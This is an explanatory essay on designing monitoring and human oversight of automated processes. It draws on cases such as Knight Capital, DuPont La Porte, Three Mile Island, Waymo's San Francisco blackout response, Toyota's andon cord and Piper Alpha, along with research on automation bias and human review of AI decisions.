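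Staff now have a much better reason to respond, but 20 times as many faulty batches go unnoticed. The factory avoids about 96 checks for each additional faulty batch it misses, so the higher threshold is worthwhile only if missing a faulty batch is less bad than doing 96 more checks. That could be true if the fault is a slightly misshapen bottle, but hardly if it is contaminated medicine.

This comparison assumes that people investigate every alarm. If they check only half the alarms at the lower threshold, they catch two or three faults, fewer than the four they would catch by checking every alarm at the higher threshold. A manager choosing a threshold needs to know how staff respond to alarms as well as how accurate the monitor is.

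Another option is to keep the sensitive threshold and check each alarm with a second, different test. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about five true alarms and one false alarm remain. If the same smear of grease can mislead both tests, the second test helps much less.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

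Knight used a program called SMARS to pass customers' orders to the exchanges, often as several smaller orders. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

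In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had previously switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

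When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account that had a limit of $2 million. Their main monitoring tool did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block further orders.

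The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the system first would have left the company with unwanted shares, but the losses would not have kept growing with each failed diagnosis.

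The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the e-mails could have averted the episode. It also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. This comparison would have measured the result independently and revealed the fault even to someone who had never heard of Power Peg. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

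### A familiar explanation at DuPont La Porte

Knight's staff did not read their warnings, whereas staff at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, where four workers died, knew about many of theirs but misunderstood them. According to CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), water had entered the pipe that supplied the toxic chemical methyl mercaptan, and in cold weather the two had formed an icelike plug that blocked it. On 14 November 2014, workers began warming the pipe with hot water. The chemical expands when heated, so they also opened valves between the pipe and a waste gas vent. They did not realise that liquid could now flow into the vent and from there into the building.

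Gas escaped during this work and set off 32 alarms on the control panel over the 17 hours before the accident. Some staff attributed the alarms to the work on the pipe and did not treat them as an emergency. They were also used to the chemical's smell of rotten cabbage. People can smell it at two parts per billion, and the legal exposure limit is 5,000 times higher, so workers had often smelled it without being harmed.

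Early on 15 November, the plug cleared and liquid methyl mercaptan ran into the vent pipes. High-pressure alarms started at 2:51 a.m. Staff thought they knew the cause of these too. Since DuPont installed a new incinerator in 2011, liquid they believed to be mostly water had regularly collected in the vent pipes, and draining it by hand had lowered the pressure many times. Draining it "just became a normal response", an investigator said in CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*.

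The control room operator asked the shift supervisor and another operator for help. Shortly after three, someone, probably the supervisor, opened drain valves on the third floor. Methyl mercaptan poured out, turned to vapour and killed the supervisor. Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms in the control room. The operator acknowledged the alarms but was concentrating on the rising pressure and did not remember them afterwards.

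At about 3:30, the operator who had gone to help made an urgent radio call. Three colleagues ran inside without breathing protection because the building had no lights or sirens to warn them of gas. One of them died, and so did his brother, who had followed with emergency respirators. The operator who had called for help was the fourth victim. The gas had been escaping for about 40 minutes before the control room understood the scale of the emergency.

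The detectors were poorly set up to reveal that scale. Their alarms sounded only at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal limit. DuPont had also capped the indoor detectors' readings at 25, although they could measure up to 50. A reading of 25 could therefore mean 25 or a concentration far above the 150 parts per million that is immediately dangerous to life. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the third floor, where the valves were, had no methyl mercaptan detector.

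The storage tank's level provided better evidence. It was falling, a sign that the chemical was flowing out, but nobody analysed the data during the first hours. The supervisor, whose job was to find the source of a leak, was dead. Emergency responders kept calling the control room operator away, partly to draw maps of the building. At 6:02, about three hours after the release began, staff turned off the tank's pump, which greatly slowed the leak.

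Meanwhile, the emergency team needed a release rate for a computer model of the gas cloud. They guessed 10 pounds an hour because the smell outdoors was faint, and the model predicted no dangerous concentration beyond the site. The CSB later used the fall in the tank's level to calculate a rate of about 9,000 pounds an hour.

Unlike the false alarms in the batch example, the 32 earlier gas alarms detected gas that was escaping, and staff had correctly identified why. More accurate detectors would not have prevented staff from relying on that familiar explanation when it no longer applied. A rule that staff must test such an explanation before acting on it might have helped, for instance by having them check whether methyl mercaptan was flowing from the tank before anyone opened a drain.

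### How an auditor can recognise weak monitoring

An auditor can find many of these weaknesses before an accident by reading the alarm log, looking at the screens and asking staff what they did about recent alarms. Several signs should cause concern:

- **Too many alarms.** Industry guidelines put the most that one operator can manage over the long term at about 12 new alarms an hour, according to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine. The figure comes largely from companies' practical experience. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood". A low rate proves little by itself, since the gas alarms at La Porte averaged only about two an hour.
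- **The same explanation every time.** The log attributes alarm after alarm to a known fault, and there is no record that anyone checked.
- **Warnings without an owner.** Messages go to a mailing list, and nobody can name the person who must act on them.
- **Readings without context.** The screen shows a value but not its limit, or the instrument's scale ends where the danger begins.
- **No independent check.** Every sign that the process is healthy comes from the process's own sensors or software.
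- **No agreed point for stopping.** Staff who are asked what reading would make them halt the process give different answers, or none.
- **Narrow repairs.** In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The company fixed that system and extended a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.
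- **Reviews that only count controls.** Knight's first assessment under the market access rule mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

If real faults are rare, the log may contain too few to judge by. The auditor can then stage a harmless one, such as slipping a few marked, cracked bottles onto the line, and time how long someone takes to act.

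## Deciding how many people must watch, and what they can do

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone with the time and skill to deal with it. Organisations that automate a process usually cut the number of people running it. They expect those who remain to watch the machine and take over if it fails, which can be harder than running the process by hand.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

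*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in chemical works, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the operator the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must then check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using that knowledge.

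The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant does so without that preparation. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

Watching is difficult too. People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens. At most, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

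Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

Automation can still make a process safer overall. In an invented example, a plant run by hand has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident a year. Automation cuts the emergencies to five a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of them, causing one accident every two years. The plant is safer even though each emergency is ten times as likely to end badly, and training could make it safer still.

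Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults, but they can practise general strategies for diagnosing them. The system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Bainbridge argued that engineers should not build a process if a failure would do unacceptable harm before a person could respond and they can't provide a reliable automatic response.

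### How well people watch and check

Bainbridge's claim about concentration rests on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. In the best known, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. They still caught most of them, so Bainbridge overstated the problem in writing that effective attention becomes "impossible" after about half an hour. But the double steps came every few minutes, while an overseer may wait months for a real fault.

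People who are paying attention can still defer to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2023) in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Automation bias was smaller but still large among the most experienced, whose accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

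*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was clearest on decision-making tasks, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating content.

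How well people and AI did together also depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better at the task than the AI can apparently also tell when to ignore it.

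These averages are imperfect evidence about oversight. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's much stronger models. They also mostly measured overall accuracy, whereas an overseer may be there to catch one disastrous error in thousands of good decisions. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the worst errors.

Overseers may also improve if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the review and found that most gave participants no such feedback, and that results were somewhat better in those that did. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with better results when people also received feedback, and worse results when they didn't. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback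 was the cause. But it would cost the bottle factory little to tell the operator when a bottle they had put back on the line later broke.

### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's decisions but don't check whether people can do this well. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and compared the functions they assign to people with research on how people behave. Green concluded that people mostly cannot perform these functions, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Green did not measure how oversight worked under each policy, so some reviewers may do better than the research suggests.

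Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges in a large American city with the algorithm whose recommendations they could reject. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked,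 and to react less strongly to recent dramatic events. These results are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Overrides can also be unfair. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges in Kentucky rejected a recommendation of release without cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A court could respond by showing judges the results of their past overrides and asking them to record what they knew that the algorithm did not. If it removed the judges' discretion instead, it would also lose the good overrides.

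People who use AI agents face a similar task many times a day, because many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure doesn't show that users approved them without looking. But someone who gets used to clicking "yes" has little reason to read the next request carefully, just as staff stop investigating alarms that are usually false. A better measure would be how many harmful requests people approve, which a company could find out by planting requests that look harmful but aren't.

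*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) also reported that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving every step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be an improvement for a coding task whose steps they can reverse, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

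### When people are wrong to intervene

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

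Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The water level in a tank called the pressuriser was rising, which suggested to the operators that the reactor had too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of letting this tank fill completely. Within minutes they stopped one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. In 1979 the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

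These operators had the authority to act and were trying to protect the reactor, but they misunderstood its condition. US regulators later told operators of similar plants to keep the emergency cooling pumps running until the temperature and pressure showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. Operators could still turn the pumps off, but only after checking the measurements the 1979 operators had misread.

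Driverless cars sometimes ask remote staff for guidance, and wrong advice can be as harmful as pressing the wrong switch. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation into a car run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. The car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. This happened even though makers of driverless cars say that the cars can reject unsafe suggestions.

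The operators at Three Mile Island should have left the automatic emergency cooling alone, while the 737 MAX pilots needed to override MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The right response depended on the information each system had and the action it took. Emergency cooling would have done little harm if the reactor had not needed it. MCAS relied on one sensor, and pushing the nose down at the wrong time could destroy the aircraft.

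An automatic protection should therefore resist override when an unnecessary activation does little harm, especially if a person would not have time to understand the situation. A person with better information should be able to override the system when it depends on a measurement that may be wrong or is operating in conditions its designers did not consider. It should also be easy to start a protection, while switching one off could require a second person's agreement or a confirming measurement. This rule is less useful for an aircraft in flight, where both acting and failing to act can be fatal, so it matters that pilots can always overpower the revised MCAS.

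### What an overseer needs

In research on overseeing AI, Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise. An effective overseer can change what happens, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of their own actions (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and wants to do the job properly. Adding time, which McDermid also required, gives a practical list:

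- **Power to act.** In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.
- **Understanding.** The crew at Three Mile Island had the controls but misread the reactor's condition.
- **Time.** Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly.
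- **Willingness.** Overseers may have the formal right to override a system but fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. They may also lose interest, because checking a machine's work can be duller than doing the work themselves.

An overseer who works without these conditions can still be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the overseer protects the organisation that designed the arrangement. For example, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator behind the wheel but not the company, which had earlier removed the second operator from its cars.

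An overseer who had the means to prevent harm and ignored a clear warning may deserve blame. Before assigning it, investigators can ask whether a competent, well-rested person in the same job could have noticed the problem and stopped it in time. If not, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

### Calculating how many staff to have

An overseer who can handle one request well may be useless if fifty arrive at once. A first estimate of the staff needed is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes.

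Suppose a company runs 500 driverless vehicles. Each sends a request for help to a remote assistant once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each vehicle sends a request every ten minutes. These figures are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 500 ÷ 120 = about 4 | 500 ÷ 10 = 50 |
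| Assistants busy if every vehicle gets a prompt answer | About 4 | About 50 |
| Assistants on duty | 8 | 8 |
| Result | Vehicles seldom wait | A long queue |

Eight assistants are more than enough on an ordinary day, when each is busy about half the time. During the power cut, 50 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants can answer only eight of them.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a vehicle that is waiting makes no new requests. Eight vehicles a minute get an answer, and each drives for ten minutes before it needs another, so at any moment only about 80 are moving and another eight are getting help. The remaining 412 are standing still, and each waits more than 50 minutes for an answer. If requests come at random times, more than half of the fleet is stationary within the first ten minutes, which leaves little time to call in extra staff.

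The company could keep 50 people on duty at all times, but most would have nothing to do on most days. It may be cheaper to reduce the number of requests. One assistant could give the same answer to every vehicle at a junction, or mark the whole area as having no power. The company could also take vehicles off the road early, since eight assistants can support about 80 of them. Letting the vehicles cross without sending a request would also end the queue, but it would remove a human check when the streets are most unusual.

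The calculation shows why a ratio of vehicles to staff is of little use by itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the vehicles request help and whether the requests tend to come at the same time. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't do the calculation.

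These assistants don't watch the vehicles continuously, either. They respond when a vehicle sends a request for help, which it may never do if its software doesn't detect its own mistake.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation and waited for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

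In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. By its account, the cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to depots more quickly.

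Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the others. The company cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Most crossings therefore went well, but the small share that failed was enough to block streets.

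*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers did not clear the cars already on the road, and some of them presumably still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot.

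The trouble also began earlier than Waymo's account suggests. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation that caused the outage found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. Later, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city counts at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars themselves, while Waymo knows of two. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

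Waymo had a telephone line for emergency workers, but it too was overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During that time, the city's emergency line was receiving about 40% more calls than usual. The blackout had increased the work of the remote assistants, the hotline staff and the dispatchers at the same time, so none of them had time for the others.

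The engineer Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence, although making the cars wait for confirmation was a design decision. Waymo could also have learned from an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

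Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes address the cause of the queue more directly than hiring would. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

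Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order from local officials (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff. A company could meet the 30-second limit in a test on a quiet afternoon and still fail in a blackout, so regulators would need to test it with many calls and many stationary cars at once. San Francisco has asked for joint exercises of this kind.

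## Deciding who may stop the process and who may restart it

An overseer may have the time and skill to deal with a problem but lack permission to act. Late one evening at the bottle factory, a packer hears grinding from the forming machine. The operator is on a break, the shift manager is in another building and the company that built the machine is in another country. The factory needs to decide in advance whether the packer may stop the machine or must find someone who can.

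### Six possible holders of stop authority

| Who may stop it | What speaks for this | What speaks against it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | The person nearest the danger can act at once | More mistaken and malicious stops; everyone may wait for someone else | Machines that stop safely and whose dangers are easy to see |
| Trained operators | They know the process and the order in which to shut it down | They may be absent, or used to explaining warnings away | Refineries and chemical plants |
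| Two people jointly | One person's mistake or malice is not enough to cause a stop | One absent or hesitant person can block it | Stops that could themselves kill people or cut off an essential service |
| A remote centre | Its staff see the whole network and the effects of a stop elsewhere | They can't see, hear or smell the site, and they depend on a communications link | Railways, pipelines and vehicle fleets |
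| The supplier | It knows the design and may be able to stop every copy with the same fault | It is far from the site and has commercial interests of its own | Software and design faults |
| A public authority | It can overrule a company that profits from continuing | It often learns of the danger late and needs legal grounds to act | Dangers across a whole fleet or industry |

An organisation can combine these. The bottle factory might let anyone stop the conveyor but let only an operator shut down the furnace. The supplier could withdraw a faulty version of the camera's software from every factory that uses it.

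Of the AI incidents that Perez classified, 241 ended in a stop. Private organisations stopped 76 of these, for example when a developer withdrew its product. Public agencies stopped 58, courts 41, platforms or cloud providers 34, and automatic cutoffs 32. These figures are poor evidence of how often people on the spot stop a system, because a worker who halts a machine before it does any harm is unlikely to appear in a database of reported incidents.

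Public authorities can be slow even when their staff see the danger. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because only a court can order that, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. Authorities may also stop too much. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

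### Why stopping should need less permission than restarting

Whoever holds the authority, a common rule is that stopping a process should need less permission than restarting it. A mistaken stop usually wastes time and some product, while a failure to stop can kill someone. The person who stops the process may have only a suspicion and a few seconds to act on it, whereas whoever restarts it has time to look inside and ask what happened. If the packer could stop the forming machine but any colleague could restart it immediately, the stop would protect nobody. The factory could therefore let anyone stop the machine but require the shift manager to inspect it and speak to the packer before restarting it.

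The rule needs exceptions. Where an abrupt stop is dangerous, as in a reactor, anyone should be able to raise the alarm, but a trained operator should carry out the shutdown. If every restart needed a manager's signature, workers would hesitate to stop the conveyor for a fallen bottle, so the permission needed for a restart should depend on the reason for the stop.

The Metropolitan Railway in London followed a similar rule before it had radio. Perez describes its 1898 rule book, which allowed all staff likely to be near an obstruction, including engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers, to signal danger. On duty, they had to carry detonators, small explosive charges that clip to the rail and go off when a wheel passes over them. If a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if one was closer, and lay detonators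 along the way to warn the next train.

A driver who heard a detonator had to stop the train, so one gatekeeper's warning was enough to stop it. The driver then had to proceed cautiously, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal rather than assume that the line was clear.

The railway could trust so many people with this power partly because they were all staff working under the same rules. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances. As trains became faster, guards had to walk too far for the method to be practical. Train crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system treat that section of track as occupied and set the signals behind the train to danger.

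### What a false stop costs the person who makes it

Suppose that stopping the forming machine costs 20,000 in lost production and, if the danger is real, averts a loss of 2 million. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, a stop is worthwhile when:

*p* × 2,000,000 > 20,000, or *p* > 1%

If the chance of a 2 million loss is exactly 1%, 100 stops cost 2 million in total and prevent one such loss. The other 99 stops turn out to have been unnecessary. A factory whose workers use their authority well may therefore see many false stops, and a manager who treats each one as a mistake punishes good decisions.

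Now suppose that the packer loses a bonus of 500 for a false stop. If the packer does nothing and the machine fails, the packer expects to lose only 1,000, because the blame will fall on several people. Someone who considered only their own money would stop the machine when:

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 500, or *p* > 33%

The packer waits until the probability of danger is about 33 times the level that justifies a stop. At a 10% probability, for example, waiting saves the company 20,000 but exposes it to an expected loss of 200,000.

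The factory could stop punishing false stops that workers make in good faith. But this wouldn't teach anyone to recognise a danger of 1%, and workers who faced no penalty might stop the machine too readily. The factory could also add a cheaper first step. If the packer can call a team leader at a cost of 100, and the leader always arrives in time and judges correctly, calling is worthwhile even when the chance of real danger is only about 1 in 20,000.

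### Toyota's line-stop cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord to call a team leader. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that the line keeps moving for a short time, then stops at a fixed position if the problem remains unsolved. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a Japanese plant with about one leader for every eight workers. Leaders arrived within seconds, and although workers pulled the cords almost constantly, the visitors saw the line stop only once.

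Toyota's own descriptions of the cord differ. A reader commenting on a Toyota UK article pointed out that the article said every worker had permission to stop the line, whereas Toyota's Kentucky plant called the cord an alert and said the line stops only if the team leader can't solve the problem. Under either description, the worker doesn't have to persuade a manager that a stop is justified. The line stops unless someone deals with the problem, much as a train driver in 1898 had to assume danger unless a signal showed otherwise.

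A BBC report (quoted in Lean Blog, 2007) found that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers". Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a virtual tour of the Kentucky plant that gives a much higher figure of 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles.

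The two figures for Kentucky are so far apart that they may come from different periods or count different things. The comparison with Ford also doesn't account for the number of workers or faults at each plant. Still, a new plant probably had more than two problems a week worth reporting. Mistrust is a plausible explanation for the low figure, since a worker who expects blame has a reason to let a fault pass. Lean Blog (2026) similarly argues that the cord works best when managers treat a pull as a contribution to quality rather than an admission of failure.

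The system is expensive because Toyota must employ enough leaders to answer the calls. A company that installed the cord without them would have either constant stoppages or workers who had learned not to pull it. The cord is easier to replace than the leaders, and Toyota has begun switching to wireless buttons, which reduce clutter and are easier to move, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons*.

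### Whether more people make a stop more likely

Giving more people stop authority should make it more likely that somebody uses it, but it also creates more opportunities for a false stop. Suppose that each person near the forming machine has a 30% chance of stopping it when the danger is real and a 1% chance of stopping it needlessly during a shift (again, invented figures). If they all act independently, the results are:

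| | One person | Any one of five people | Two people who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stop when the danger is real | 30% | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% | 0.3² = 9% |
| Chance of a false stop in a shift | 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ = about 5% | 0.01² = 0.01% |

If each false stop costs 20,000, allowing five people to stop the process instead of one adds an average of about 780 per shift to the cost of false stops. It also makes someone much more likely to avert a loss of 2 million when a real danger arises. The change pays for itself if such dangers arise more than about once in 1,350 shifts, or once in 15 months at three shifts a day.

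Requiring two people to agree almost eliminates false stops, but they miss 91% of real dangers. This would be a poor rule for stopping the forming machine, but it makes more sense for restarting it, when there is time to fetch a second person and a refusal does less harm.

People rarely act independently. They look to one another to judge whether something is wrong, and those who stay calm because they haven't understood the situation can reassure everyone else. Each may also expect another person to act. If each of the twelve or so people who walked past the man on the Davis station escalator had independently had a 30% chance of stopping it, somebody would almost certainly have done so. If the presence of four colleagues cut each worker's chance of acting from 30% to 7%, five workers would be no more likely to stop the machine than one alone.

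Several people can also miss a danger for the same reason. Suppose that half of all faults in the forming machine are too quiet for anyone to hear, and that each worker has a 60% chance of acting on the others. Each worker still acts 30% of the time overall, but five of them will stop the machine only 49% of the time, rather than the 83% expected if they missed faults independently. Adding more workers could never bring this above 50%, whereas a vibration sensor might. For faults that people can hear, the factory could make one named person on each shift responsible for stopping the machine, so that this person could not assume somebody else would do it. Everyone else would still be free to stop it too.

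### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept producing

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 175 kilometres from Aberdeen. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, it gathered gas from two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, and processed it with its own. A speaker at a workshop of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, said that more than 200 miles of constantly pressurised pipelines connected the platforms to each other and to the shore.

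On 6 July 1988, escaping gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept producing while it burned. By some accounts, the manager on Tartan needed permission from managers onshore to shut off the gas. According to the blog moonmetrix, the first explosions also cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdown of Tartan and Claymore. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst the gas pipe from Tartan and a fireball engulfed Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

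It is uncertain how many of them an earlier shutdown would have saved. The pipe from Tartan already held gas under pressure, and closing a valve on Tartan would not have emptied it. But if Tartan kept producing, it could only supply more fuel.

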